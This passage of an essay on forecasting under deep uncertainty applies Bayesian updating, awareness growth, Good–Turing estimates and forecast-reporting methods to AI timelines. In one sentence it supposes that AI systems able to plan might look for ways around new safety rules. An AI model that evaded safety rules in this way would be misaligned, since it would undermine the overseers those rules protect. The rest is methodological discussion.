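Davidson (2026) was surprised too. In *Updates from METR report*, he wrote that AI was already speeding up research much more than he had realised, and suggested that it might be helping more with coding than expected or doing better at research itself. His surprise makes a simple bug in the AI Futures Project's code a less likely explanation, but many forecasters could still have shared a mistaken assumption.

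### How much the surprise should count against the model

Even someone who was 90% sure of the model in August, instead of the 80% in the earlier example, should have lost much of that confidence. With the same 4% and 30% chances of such a speed-up, the chance that the model is wrong becomes

0.10 × 0.30 / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.04) ≈ 45%

The result depends heavily on the assumed 30%. If a wrong model would have made the speed-up only 10% likely, the result is about 22%. An unexpected development is weaker evidence against a model when the plausible alternatives would also have given it a low probability.

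The calculation also treats the 1.7-fold speed-up as certain, but it is an estimate and could be wrong. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Suppose measurement error would produce an estimate this high 15% of the time even if the AI Futures model were right. Replacing the 4% with 15% reduces the chance that the model is wrong to about 18%. Ord and colleagues' formula therefore applies to the new evidence as much as to the old forecast, and a forecaster who abandons her model for METR's estimate still has to allow for error in that estimate.

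When growth compounds, small errors can also shift forecast dates a lot. Mowshowitz thought the revisions went in the right direction, but warned that past observations were noisy and that slight differences in acceleration could change the timing dramatically. He asked whether people should be so sensitive to the exact points on one of Anthropic's graphs.

Whatever METR's figure turns out to be, it leaves part of the model untested. The AI Futures Project gives AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, and expects it to follow quickly once an AI takes over AI research. Tadepalli points out that sceptics dispute this step, because they think progress in other fields may be limited by how fast developers can collect data from the outside world. METR studied only AI research, so filtering the simulations to match its report can change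 the expected date of AI taking over that research, but provides no new evidence about how quickly AI would then outperform experts in other fields.

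## Possibilities that are not on the list

Testing a model's inputs or asking someone else to rebuild it will not reveal a possibility that nobody involved has thought of. In 1981 the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick imagined a critic of their field who objected that any risk analysis is a finite list of scenarios and worried "about those you haven't thought of". They answered by adding a catch-all category for every scenario they had left out. Derbyshire (2026) retells the exchange in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*. The catch-all makes the list complete, but somebody has to decide how likely it is.

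*Beyond Uncertainty*, by Steele and Stefánsson, centres on a puzzle about becoming aware of new possibilities. People can't predict which new possibility they will become aware of, because to predict it they would already have to be aware of it. Yet they often predict, correctly, that they will become aware of something. Someone who goes to a film festival to discover new genres can't name those genres in advance, but she can still compare the festival with an evening at home.

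Steele and Stefánsson think new technology justifies the same expectation on a larger scale. When scientists first sent data between house-sized computers in the late 1960s, most people could not have foreseen pocket computers with access to nearly all human knowledge. They could still have expected to be missing something important, because the situation was new and complicated, and similar situations had surprised people before.

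### Expansion and refinement

A tenant is deciding whether to buy a flat. She has considered that her rent might rise, stay the same or fall. Then she realises that her landlord might sell, which would leave her with no flat to rent. Her awareness has grown by expansion, because the new possibility is incompatible with everything on her old list. Next she realises that interest rates might change, which would affect the cost of a mortgage whatever her landlord does. This is growth by refinement, because it divides possibilities she already had into more detailed ones, such as "the rent rises and interest rates rise".

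Forecasters can add possibilities about AI by expanding their list or by refining it. For example, a forecaster might list possible dates for the automation of AI research, plus "never". She expands the list if she adds the possibility that experts permanently disagree about whether AI research has been automated. She refines it if she divides each date according to whether a government controls the first company to automate it.

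A catch-all entry only deals with expansion, the discovery of possibilities missing from the list. A forecaster could list every possible arrival date for a technology, correctly assign almost no probability to "something else", and still overlook who will control the technology, even though the consequences may depend mostly on that. Steele and Stefánsson therefore allow listed entries to be coarse, meaning that each may turn out to contain several outcomes of very different value.

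### A decision with a "??" column

Solar radiation management is a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do naturally. Nobody has tried it on anything like the scale it would take to offset climate change, and its side effects are mostly unknown. Steele and Stefánsson represent the decision with a table that has a column for each event the policymaker can describe and a last column, headed "??", for the rest. Here is a small version with invented probabilities and values:

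| | Particles work as predicted (60%) | Particles work but cause severe smog (30%) | ?? (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 10 | 2 | −100 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deploying is better in both of the cases that the policymaker can describe. But its expected value over all three columns is

0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × (−100) = −3.4

so she refrains. She doesn't need a special rule about caution to reach this answer. She weighs the catch-all by its probability and value, as she would any other event.

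The zero in the bottom right-hand corner matters as much as the −100 above it. If the policymaker refrains, the planet keeps warming, and warming could also have effects that nobody has listed. If she valued those effects at −40, refraining would be worth −4 overall and she should deploy. People who object to a technology because of its unknown side effects also have to consider the unknown effects of doing without it.

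Observers can sometimes work backwards from a choice to the value someone places on the unknown. With the other figures in the table fixed, deploying is worthwhile unless its value in the last column is below −66, so a policymaker who refuses to deploy must think the value is lower than that. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, apply this reasoning to parenthood. Someone who would prefer to have a child in every case she can describe, but decides against it, must think the cases she can't describe are bad enough to outweigh the rest.

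This doesn't show that her view of the unknown is reasonable, and anyone can justify rejecting anything by putting a low enough value in the last column. The philosopher Laurie Paul doubts that people can rationally assign values to experiences very unlike any they have had. Steele and Stefánsson reply that a person can ask how someone with her own preferences and beliefs, but greater awareness, would judge the outcome. For solar radiation management, they suggest that a policymaker might consider what unforeseen effects earlier technologies had. If most were harmful disruptions, she has a reason to choose a negative figure, but hardly one as exact as −100.

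### Reverse Bayesianism

When a new possibility joins the list, the forecaster has to take probability from somewhere else. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this called Reverse Bayesianism. If A and B are two possibilities from the old list that can't both be true, the ratio between their probabilities should stay the same:

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

P stands for the forecaster's credences before her awareness grows and P⁺ for her credences afterwards. Suppose the tenant gave 60% to a higher rent and 40% to a rent that stays the same or falls. If she now gives 20% to a sale, she divides the other 80% in the same 60:40 ratio, giving 48% to a higher rent and 32% to the other outcome.

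Steele and Stefánsson describe a case where the rule gives the wrong answer. Your partner told you she was working late, but you see her go into your best friend's house. You conclude that they are far more likely to be having an affair than to be just good friends. Someone then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. The party would explain both the lie and the visit, and people who plan a party together may well be friends. An affair should now seem less likely relative to friendship, so the ratio between two old possibilities has changed.

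A defender of the rule could reply that "they are having an affair" means something different once the party is on the list, so the two ratios concern different claims. Steele and Stefánsson find this reply ad hoc. It would also make the rule useless to a forecaster, who wants to know what to do with the claims she started with.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is a similar case from science. People could consider ages of 30 million and 3 billion years before they knew about radioactive decay. Because decay heats the planet from inside, it makes the greater age much more plausible relative to the smaller one. The party is the cleaner counterexample, because your friend has only mentioned a possibility, whereas scientists obtained evidence that radioactive decay happens. In either case, someone who adds a possibility to a list has to consider which of the old ones it supports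 and can't simply scale down all the old ones equally.

### Awareness Reflection

Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule settles how people should revise their credences after an unexpected discovery, but they defend a rule for people who expect to become aware of new possibilities. This rule, Awareness Reflection, says that a person's present credence in a claim should equal the average of the credences she expects to have once she is more aware, provided that nothing else about her changes. It extends conservation of expected evidence to possibilities that she can't yet name.

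Suppose someone planning a trip to the beach gives 40% to sun, 40% to cloud and 20% to some other weather that she can't think of, which is in fact mist. She expects that once she has thought of it, she will either give 60% to sun and 20% to cloud, or the reverse, and she considers these equally likely. Her expected credence in sun is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%, the same as it is now, so she satisfies Awareness Reflection. But she is certain to violate Reverse Bayesianism, because she now considers sun and cloud equally likely and will later consider one three times as likely as the other.

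A person who violates Awareness Reflection can be made to lose money for certain. If she gives sun a 40% chance today but knows that she will give it 30% when she is more aware, a bookmaker can sell her a bet for 40 cents that pays a dollar if it is sunny. He can later buy it back for 30 cents, so she loses ten cents whatever the weather.

The rule applies only if she does not expect the experience to distort her judgement, as a drug might, and has some idea of what her later credences could be. For example, if she thinks that obstacles nobody has listed usually delay new technologies, she should already forecast later dates than her model implies.

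### Whether a catch-all can have a probability

Several philosophers have argued that a catch-all such as "none of the above" can't have a meaningful probability. Scientists judge a theory by comparing its predictions with the evidence, and a catch-all makes no predictions. Some of these philosophers concluded that the orthodox Bayesian account of rational belief needs changing, because it requires a person's probabilities to cover every possibility, including those she has never considered.

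de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the orthodox account. Imagine someone who receives a wrapped book and has considered only that it might be a novel or a collection of poems. She has never heard of short stories. If she knows that the giver loves experimental literature, she has good reason to think the book is something else, even though she can't say what. A physicist who knows how many successful theories scientists later abandoned can likewise be fairly confident that the true theory is one nobody has formulated. Evidence can therefore bear on a catch-all even when nobody can describe what is in it.

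Ordinary possibilities can also be obscure. De Canson points out that a person with no training in physics understands "supersymmetry" no better than "some other theory". Even when people understand two theories well, the evidence may hardly favour either. If such difficulties were a reason not to assign probabilities, forecasters would have to give up most of the questions that interest them.

On de Canson's view, someone who learns about short stories divides "something else" into "short stories" and "something else still", so all awareness growth is refinement. Steele and Stefánsson object that nobody can grasp a catch-all containing every other way the world might be, and that many people don't have one in mind. But they accept a more modest catch-all for people who suspect their lists are incomplete. It stands for a broad class of developments those people might later be able to describe,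 and it can have a probability. The dispute therefore matters little to a forecaster who has already put "something else" on her list.

De Canson shows that a catch-all can have a well-founded probability, but her examples rely on specific background knowledge. The person with the wrapped book would be guessing if she didn't know the giver's tastes. A technology forecaster needs comparable information about what lists like her own tend to omit.

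### Past lists were incomplete

Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, look for that information in experience. They prove that in a standard logical model of belief, a player in a game can't believe that there are possibilities he is unaware of. They argue that a sensible person can still come to believe this by induction. She has often discovered possibilities she had overlooked, so she should expect to discover more. She can also see that other people overlook things, and has no reason to consider herself an exception.

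Grant and Quiggin suggest that people could act on this by adopting rules of thumb, such as excluding an action if experience supports the claim that it will have unforeseen consequences. They connect this to the precautionary principle, which regulators often invoke for environmental risks.

The induction alone is too broad to guide decisions. Every list omits something, so a rule against any action with unforeseen consequences would exclude almost everything new. It is more useful for a decision-maker to ask how often the missing item would have changed the choice.

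Steele and Stefánsson tell a simplified version of a case from Australia, where the authorities released a moth in the 1920s to control the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. Their imaginary conservationist considers only whether the moth will eat the cactus and forgets that it could become a pest itself. The real moth eradicated the cactus, so a decision that ignored this risk would still have turned out well. Other species that Australia introduced to control pests did much worse. To learn how often an omission matters, a forecaster needs to count the successes as well as the failures, which are easier to remember.

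### Mirror life

The argument can be tested on a recent omission, the risk from mirror life. Many molecules in living things have a handedness. Natural proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, for example, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made of molecules with the opposite handedness. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might evade much of the immune system in people, animals and plants. The viruses and other organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. The scientists thought that building one was probably at least a decade away, and recommended against trying without compelling evidence that it would be safe.

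Someone who listed biological risks in 2023 could easily have left this out. By Grant and Quiggin's argument, she should have expected her list to be incomplete, and she would have been right. But she could not have used the argument to work out what was missing or how dangerous it was, so it would have helped her little in deciding what to do.

Whether mirror life was unlisted or neglected depends on whose list one considers. Like greenhouse warming in 1904, it was an unlisted possibility for anyone who had never heard of it, such as a pandemic planner outside the field. But *Wired* had published an article about mirror cells in 2010, under the headline claim that they could transform science or kill us all, and a planner who had read it and never followed it up had neglected the risk. Some of the 38 scientists had themselves been working towards mirror cells and had apparently underestimated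 the danger, which is closer to a model failure.

A planner could have learned about mirror life by asking enough synthetic biologists what their field might produce. If most important omissions could be found this way, forecasters can shrink the catch-all category by consulting people in more fields.

We can't judge from mirror life how often lists of risks omit something important. It is a biased example because people discuss it precisely as a danger that experts had overlooked. A fairer test would be to collect old lists of risks, including those that held up well, and count how many lacked an item that later proved important. Mirror life would be hard to classify even then, because nobody has built a mirror bacterium and the danger is still a prediction.

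### The Good–Turing estimate

Induction suggests that a list is incomplete, but a forecaster also wants to know how likely the next event is to be something new. Biologists have a similar problem when they survey an unfamiliar forest and keep finding new species. According to Zabell's *Predicting the Unpredictable* (1992), Alan Turing noticed while breaking codes during the Second World War that it is useful to count how many types have appeared once, how many have appeared twice, and so on. I. J. Good, his statistical assistant, developed the idea after the war.

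The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be a new type is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. Imagine a company that has recorded 40 accidents involving its AI systems and sorted them into types. Six of the types have happened only once. The estimated chance that the next accident will be of a new type is

6 / 40 = 15%

This works because the types that have happened once were also missing from the list until they happened. If the 40 accidents are put in random order, the last one is new compared with the other 39 only if it belongs to one of the six types that happened once, a chance of 6 in 40. The next accident should have about the same chance of being new if it comes from the same source as the earlier ones.

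The estimate is imprecise with so few events. The company could easily have recorded three or nine one-off types by chance, which would have given 7.5% or 22.5%. The estimate also depends on how finely the company sorts its accidents. It is 100% if an investigator describes each accident in so much detail that no two are alike, because every type has then happened once, and zero if she files them all under "software problem". She therefore has to choose categories that matter for the decision, such as accidents that would require different safeguards.

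### Predicting new species

Before an explorer knows that giant pandas exist, she can't assign a probability to seeing one. But as Zabell explains, she can assign probabilities in advance to how many species she will find and how common the most common one will be, because neither depends on the species' names. He traces the problem to the 18th century, when Richard Price considered a die with an unknown number of sides and observed that the first throw shows only that the die has the side that came up.

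Zabell illustrates his solution with an urn. In the simplest version, the urn starts with a single black ball. Whenever you draw the black ball, you put it back along with a ball of a new colour. If you draw a coloured ball, you put it back with another of the same colour. Each colour other than black represents a species, so drawing the black ball means discovering a new one.

After n draws, the urn contains n coloured balls and the black one. If the black ball has as much chance of coming up as θ coloured balls together, the chance that the next draw reveals a new species is

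θ / (θ + n)

A species that has already appeared k times has a chance of k / (θ + n). The number θ measures how varied the forecaster expects the world to be. With 40 observations, different choices of θ give these results:

| θ | Expected number of types in the first 40 observations | Chance that the next one is new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 4 | 2.4% |
| 7 | about 14 | 14.9% |
| 20 | about 22 | 33.3% |

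The forecaster can use her record to choose θ. If the company's 40 accidents fall into about 14 types, θ should be around 7. With that value, the formula also predicts that about six types will have happened exactly once, which is what the company found. Its 14.9% agrees with the Good–Turing estimate.

With θ at 7, the chance that at least one of the next ten accidents is of a new type is about 77%. A company can therefore be fairly confident that its next accident will be of a familiar type and still expect a new type among the next ten.

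The mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed a rule of this kind in 1838 without justifying it. Zabell shows that with θ set to 1 and no species known in advance, De Morgan's rule follows from a standard way of representing ignorance about which species exist. This gives the formula some justification, but it doesn't show that θ should be 1. When someone has only a few observations, her answer depends mostly on the θ she chose at the start.

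### Why new technology strains these estimates

Both methods assume that the order of the observations carries no information, so they treat the forty-first accident as if it could have occurred anywhere in the record. This is reasonable for a short survey of a forest, but much less so if the company's first 40 accidents involved chatbots and the next one will involve agents that can spend money and run experiments. In that case, 15% is probably too low an estimate of the chance that the next accident will be of a new type.

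Zabell's formula also gives new types a lower chance as the record grows. With θ at 7, the chance that the next accident is of a new type falls from 14.9% after 40 accidents to 1.7% after 400. This suits a forest where explorers run out of common species to discover, but not an industry that keeps releasing new kinds of system. Zabell mentions a model by the philosopher Theo Kuipers in which the chance of something new does not approach zero. A forecaster who used it would have to choose the long-run rate, and she would have little evidence for that choice if the technology were new.

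Some possibilities arise only after the forecaster has written her list. Derbyshire gives the example of banks, which look for ways around each new regulation and so create risks that the regulators had not analysed. AI companies could respond to safety rules in the same way, as might AI systems that can plan. An urn whose black ball has a fixed weight doesn't represent this, because the colours drawn never affect the chance that the next one is new.

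With no record, n is zero and Zabell's formula gives a 100% chance of something new, which means only that the first event can't repeat an earlier one. The estimates also don't measure harm. All six of the company's one-off accidents could have been trivial, and the next new one could still be a disaster. To fill in the last column of the solar radiation table, a policymaker needs to know both how likely the unlisted outcomes are and how bad they would be.

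These methods are more useful where forecasters have answered many similar questions. For example, forecasters could count how often a question ends in a way its author had not listed. This happened to one of the AI Digest's four questions about OpenAI's risk ratings, when the company dropped the category. Four questions are far too few to give a reliable rate, but a forecasting site with more than a thousand resolved questions could provide one. The rate would apply best to new questions of the same kind, and less well to the effects of superhuman AI.

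### People leave too little room

Psychologists have found that people tend to give catch-all categories too little probability. In an experiment that Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1978, people estimated how often each reason on a list was to blame for a car not starting. When the researchers removed several important reasons from the list, people moved only a small part of the probability of those reasons to "all other problems", when they should have moved all of it.

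Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found a related effect in 1994. People estimated, on average, a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had natural causes. Another group considered heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73%. People judge a category more likely when its contents are listed, which nobody can do for a catch-all category.

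Michael Smithson and Yakov Ben-Haim later called the resulting error catch-all underestimation bias. The experiments are only indirect evidence about forecasts of new technology, because the researchers knew what they had left out and the participants could have thought of much of it themselves. Smithson (2019), in *Incompletely Known Sample Spaces*, notes that there is very little research on how people form beliefs when they don't know all the possible outcomes. Technology forecasters probably err in the same direction, since their catch-all is at least as vague as "all other problems", but the size of the error may differ. Some may also overcorrect and give the catch-all too much probability, especially if they have just read about an unexpected risk such as mirror life.

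Derbyshire describes what happens when the catch-all is too small. Suppose a forecaster gives it 2%, and then a new possibility appears that should get 20%. At least 18 percentage points have to come from the possibilities she had already listed. If she cuts them all in proportion, a catastrophe she had put at 5% falls to about 4%, and policymakers may pay less attention to it, even if the new possibility gives no reason to think the catastrophe less likely. Derbyshire prefers to follow the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who refused to give the catch-all a probability, though some published tables of catastrophic risks include a figure for unforeseen ones. A forecaster who does use probabilities can apply Awareness Reflection, which implies that 2% was too low from the start if she could have predicted that possibilities of this size would keep turning up.

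## How to state a forecast that leaves room for surprise

A forecaster who has allowed for a faulty model and for possibilities she can't name still has to tell other people what she believes. Parker and Risbey require that her statement be faithful and complete. It is faithful if it accurately describes how uncertain she thinks the matter is, and complete if it takes account of every significant source of uncertainty and all her relevant evidence.

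Suppose a forecaster's model gives a 50% chance that transformative AI will arrive by the end of 2030. She tried many values for the growth of computing power but only one for the pace of software progress, although she thinks both matter. If she publishes the 50% without mentioning this, her report is incomplete. It is also unfaithful, because she knows about the gap and doesn't really believe the figure. If she had never thought about software progress, her report would still be incomplete, but she would have made it in good faith.

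Parker and Risbey consider a report good enough if it wouldn't lead a decision-maker to a substantially different decision than a perfect one would. Exaggerated doubt can fail this test as badly as exaggerated confidence, since people may put off acting if they think nobody knows anything.

The statistician Leonard Smith is stricter in *Never expect the expectation* (2018). He says a probability that assumes a perfect model is irrelevant to decisions unless the forecaster also puts a number on the effect of the model's flaws, and he thinks advisers should sometimes withdraw even the best forecast available. According to Parker and Risbey, he has also proposed publishing the "probability of a big surprise" next to the model's result. The forecaster could write that her model gives 50% by the end of 2030, and that she sees a 20% chance of an outcome far outside anything the model predicts.

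### Seven levels of precision

Parker and Risbey list seven ways to report uncertainty. The examples here apply them to the arrival date of transformative AI, using invented figures.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Full probability distribution | A probability for every year from 2027 onwards |
| Range with an exact probability | An 80% chance that it arrives between 2029 and 2070 |
| Range with an imprecise probability | A 60% to 90% chance that it arrives between 2029 and 2070 |
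| Plausible range, no probability | Any date from 2027 to 2150 is plausible |
| Order of magnitude | It is decades away, not years or centuries |
| Direction only | It is further off than most people think, but it is unclear by how much |
| Near ignorance | We know almost nothing about when it will arrive |

A forecaster should choose the form of forecast that matches what she believes, but people often choose the form before they look at the evidence. The United Kingdom's 2009 climate projections, for example, set out to give probabilities for a long list of quantities, including the change in rainfall on London's wettest summer day in the 2080s. Parker and Risbey think the science of the time clearly couldn't support an exact probability for that change.

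They recommend that anyone who publishes a full distribution be able to justify its 5% and 95% points and its shape, and move to a less precise form if she can't. They also recommend that anyone who publishes a plausible range imagine that the true value lies a little outside it and ask how that could happen. For example, a forecaster whose range ends in 2045 could ask how transformative AI might arrive in 2050 instead. If she quickly thinks of an explanation, such as a war over Taiwan that cuts off the supply of advanced chips for years, her range is too narrow.

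Few published AI forecasts would pass the first check, because hardly anyone could explain why a 90% date should be 2070 rather than 2090. But a forecaster who instead says only "any date from 2027 to 2150" leaves out her knowledge that some of those dates are much more likely than others.

### Whether a forecast can allow for genuine surprises

Parker and Risbey call a surprise genuine if it comes from a factor that the forecaster hadn't recognised as even potentially relevant. It may seem impossible to allow for such a thing. They reply that people can judge whether a genuine surprise is likely without knowing what it will be, and they name five conditions that make one more likely:

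- **Complexity.** There are more interactions to overlook, and a small gap in knowledge can lead to a large error. AI progress depends on researchers, chip factories, investors and governments, who all react to one another.
- **Limited knowledge.** Forecasters still disagree about what sets the pace of AI research.
- **Overconfidence.** The superforecasters who gave a 2.3% chance to the Olympiad result had more confidence in slow progress than they should have.
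- **Earlier genuine surprises.** Parker and Risbey's example is the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which scientists later traced to an interaction between industrial chemicals, clouds and sunlight that nobody had known about.
- **New conditions.** AI systems do a growing share of AI research, which has no precedent.

Almost none of these conditions apply to someone who takes an aspirin for a familiar headache, and the risk of surprise is negligible. AI clearly meets four of them. The record of earlier surprises is harder to interpret, because a few people had described much of the recent progress in advance. That progress may have surprised only the forecasters who ignored them.

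Parker and Risbey think that a forecaster can rarely, if ever, justify an exact probability for a surprise, and should therefore make the whole report less precise. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did this in 2007. Its experts took studies that gave 90% ranges for future warming, widened many of the ranges, and still called the results only "likely", meaning a probability above 66%. Parker and Risbey approve, but complain that such reports often left unclear whether an adjustment covered unknown factors or only known ones that modelers had explored poorly.

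The advice against exact probabilities is sound for a one-off event, but too strict when a forecaster has a long record of similar questions and can count how often the answer was something nobody had listed. In either case, the five conditions are a reason for her to be less sure of a date, but not a reason to move it earlier or later.

### Ord's argument for broad timelines

In the Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, Toby Ord argues from the disagreement among experts:

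1. Intelligent, well-informed people have studied the evidence and still disagree widely about when transformative AI will arrive.
2. Someone who is confident in a narrow range of dates must think it very unlikely that the people who disagree with her see the matter more clearly than she does.
3. She has no right to think so. Among equally well-placed people, the other side sees more clearly about half the time. The experts also draw on evidence from several fields, which no single person can judge.
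4. So she should spread her probability over a wide range of dates.

Ord adds that the experts' own distributions are wide. In the leading estimates Epoch AI collected in 2023, every 80% interval covered at least 50 years. Even Kokotajlo's 2026 interval covered more than two decades. Ord doesn't think the disagreement comes from stubbornness, since both camps have moved their dates earlier as evidence came in.

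Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He gives such AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years.

Step 3 is the easiest to dispute, because some forecasters are better placed than others. Superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, so it seems reasonable to give them less weight on AI. However, the track records are short, and forecasters who did well on short-term questions were about as worried about catastrophe by 2100 as those who did badly. Unequal weights are fair, but giving the other side almost no weight would require much better evidence than anyone now has.

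Step 1 also has a problem, because some of the disagreement is about words. In Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July, Ord lists 14 common mistakes, including forecasting very different things under the same name. If one expert is forecasting when AI research will be automated and another when all remote work will be, they could both be right. Combining their dates would widen the forecast without reflecting any real doubt. Anyone who accepts Ord's argument should convert the forecasts to the same event before combining them.

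The main objection to breadth is that it can hide evidence. Imagine a forecaster who has seen an AI company's internal data and puts transformative AI by the end of 2030 at 60%. She lowers this to 33% out of respect for other experts' views and publishes only the lower figure. Her readers can't tell that she has seen anything unusual. If they average her 33% with the same experts' forecasts, they count those experts twice. She can avoid this by publishing both figures and explaining the difference. Lifland and colleagues similarly list their models' results separately from their "all-things-considered" forecasts.

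### Mixing three forecasts

A mixture forecast is a weighted average of the probabilities that several people or models give. Ord thinks that readers could do a lot worse than to mix three forecasts from 2023, by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil. Suppose that three forecasters give chances of 60%, 30% and 10% that transformative AI will arrive by the end of 2030. With equal weights, the mixture is

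(60% + 30% + 10%) / 3 ≈ 33%

If three forecasters give median dates of 2029, 2036 and 2055, the average date is 2040, a year that all three might consider unlikely. Averaging their full probability distributions instead keeps both the early and the late dates.

The weights should change when one forecaster predicts new evidence better than the others. Suppose a report now finds a sharp acceleration in AI research, and the three forecasters had put the chance of such a report at 40%, 20% and 10%. Each new weight is the old weight multiplied by the chance that forecaster gave, scaled so that the weights sum to 100%.

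| Forecaster | Arrival by end of 2030 | Old weight | Chance of such a report | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 60% | 33% | 40% | 57% |
| Middle | 30% | 33% | 20% | 29% |
| Slow | 10% | 33% | 10% | 14% |

The mixture rises from 33% to about 44% if the forecasters keep their figures of 60%, 30% and 10%. If the report also makes each of them expect earlier dates, the mixture rises further.

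The new weights depend only on the ratios between the chances. If the three forecasters had given the report chances of 4%, 2% and 1%, the weights would be the same, even though the report would have astonished all of them. Something like this happened with METR's November report, which was unexpected even under the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Someone who only reweights will favour the least mistaken forecaster and may not notice that all three have failed.

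She can guard against this by adding a fourth entry for the possibility that none of the three views is adequate. Suppose it starts with a weight of 10%, the others have 30% each, and it gives the report a 10% chance. After the report, its weight is

0.10 × 0.10 / (0.30 × 0.04 + 0.30 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.10) ≈ 32%

Its weight has tripled, which is a useful warning. But to complete the mixture, she also has to estimate how likely transformative AI is by 2030 if all three views are wrong, and she has little to base that on.

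### A range of probabilities

Instead of averaging the three forecasts, she could report a chance of "between 10% and 60%". This is a range of probabilities for a single event, unlike an 80% interval, which covers possible dates.

Parker and Risbey give an example in which it matters whether an expert reports a range or a single number. A decision-maker will adopt a policy only if the probability of some event is above 65%. An expert thinks the evidence supports anything from 60% to 80%, but reports 70%, so the decision-maker adopts the policy, which she might not have done if she had seen the range.

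The AI forecast can raise the same difficulty. Suppose a safety programme costs $1 billion and will prevent $4 billion of harm if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2030, but none otherwise. It is worth funding if the chance of arrival by then is above 25%. At 33%, the expected gain after costs is $320 million. At 60% it is $1.4 billion, but at 10% there is an expected loss of $600 million. If a government has only the range of 10% to 60%, it could fund the programme because it pays at some probabilities in the range, or reject it because it does not pay at every one.

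A range is more helpful when every value in it leads to the same decision. If the programme cost $200 million, it would be worth funding at any chance above 5%, and the government could go ahead without deciding which forecaster to believe. Parker and Risbey therefore suggest that anyone who commissions a report should say which thresholds matter. If only outcomes with more than a 1-in-200 chance matter, the scientists can concentrate on outcomes whose chance might be above or below that threshold.

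The main objection is that ranges are hard to score. A common measure for single probabilities is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 33% scores about 0.11 if AI doesn't arrive in time and 0.45 if it does. A range of 10% to 60% could score from 0.01 to 0.36 in the first case and from 0.16 to 0.81 in the second, depending on which number in the range one uses.

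Probability ranges are hard to check against outcomes, and a larger set of forecasts only partly solves this. If a forecaster gave a range of 10% to 60% for each of a hundred separate events, anywhere from 10 to 60 of them could happen without contradicting her. Someone who always answered "0% to 100%" could never be wrong. A scorer could reward narrow ranges, but forecasters would then have an incentive to report narrower ranges than they actually believe.

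### One number and its resilience

In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Lewis proposes that forecasters instead state their best estimate exactly and add its resilience, which is how little they expect it to change with more work. One of his examples is a 12% chance that the United Nations will declare a famine in South Sudan this year, with the comment that he would expect his estimate to move by six percentage points after another five hours of work. The AI forecast might become "33%, but I'd expect to move by about ten points after another month of research".

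Two 50% forecasts can differ in how much new information would change them. Someone who gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads wouldn't change her estimate after a month of study. She might also give a 50% chance that it is before noon in a town she has never heard of, but a few seconds on the internet would move that estimate close to 0% or 100%. Lewis wants forecasts to show this difference, which vague words and round numbers fail to do.

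Lewis also thinks that rounding loses information. Rounding the famine estimate from 12% to 10% changes it by a sixth, and the error carries over into every calculation that uses it. In research he cites, sorting forecasts into seven bins made even mediocre forecasters less accurate. Rounding to the nearest ten percentage points did detectable harm only to superforecasters, and rounding to the nearest five did no detectable harm. Lewis suspects it still did some harm, too small to detect. He may be right, but the loss is small in any case. Using seven bins worsened a typical forecaster's Brier score by only about 1%, and the difference between 30% and 33% is trivial compared with a dispute between 10% and 60%.

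A statement of resilience has to obey conservation of expected evidence. One of Lewis's sample phrasings gives an estimate of 0.37 and adds that an hour's thought would probably double or halve it. That means ending at 74% or 18.5%. If the two were equally likely, they would average about 46%, and the present estimate should be 46% too. For 37% to be right, the fall has to be twice as likely as the rise:

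1/3 × 74% + 2/3 × 18.5% = 37%

Resilience is most useful for deciding whether to study a question further before acting. If the forecast for the $1 billion programme is 33%, and a month of research is equally likely to move it to 43% or 23%, the government would fund the programme at 43% and drop it at 23%. The research raises the expected gain from about $333 million to $367 million, so it is worth up to $33 million. If the research would instead move the forecast by 25 points either way, it is worth about $333 million. The best estimate is 33% in both cases, but the less resilient forecast justifies ten times as much spending on research.

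One objection is that forecasters can only guess how resilient their forecasts are. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's first-quarter update said their own dates fell between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After looking at the numbers more closely, but without learning anything new about AI, they found they were close to Lifland on both milestones and admitted that their views "aren't that stable on reflection".

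Lewis answers that people can check their guesses. A forecaster can write down how far she expects more work to move her estimate, then do the work and compare. If she usually predicts a change of ten points and moves by twenty, she learns that her estimates are less resilient than she thought. However, a stubborn person who predicts no change and never changes her mind would pass this check perfectly, because it measures how well she knows her own habits of thought rather than how well she knows the subject.

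More thought is also different from new evidence. Lifland and colleagues might well have kept the dates they published in August 2026 after another month of thinking, because thinking could not have revealed what METR later found inside Anthropic. A forecaster can therefore give one figure for how much her forecast would change after more study and another for how much the coming year's news might change it.

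### Potential surprise

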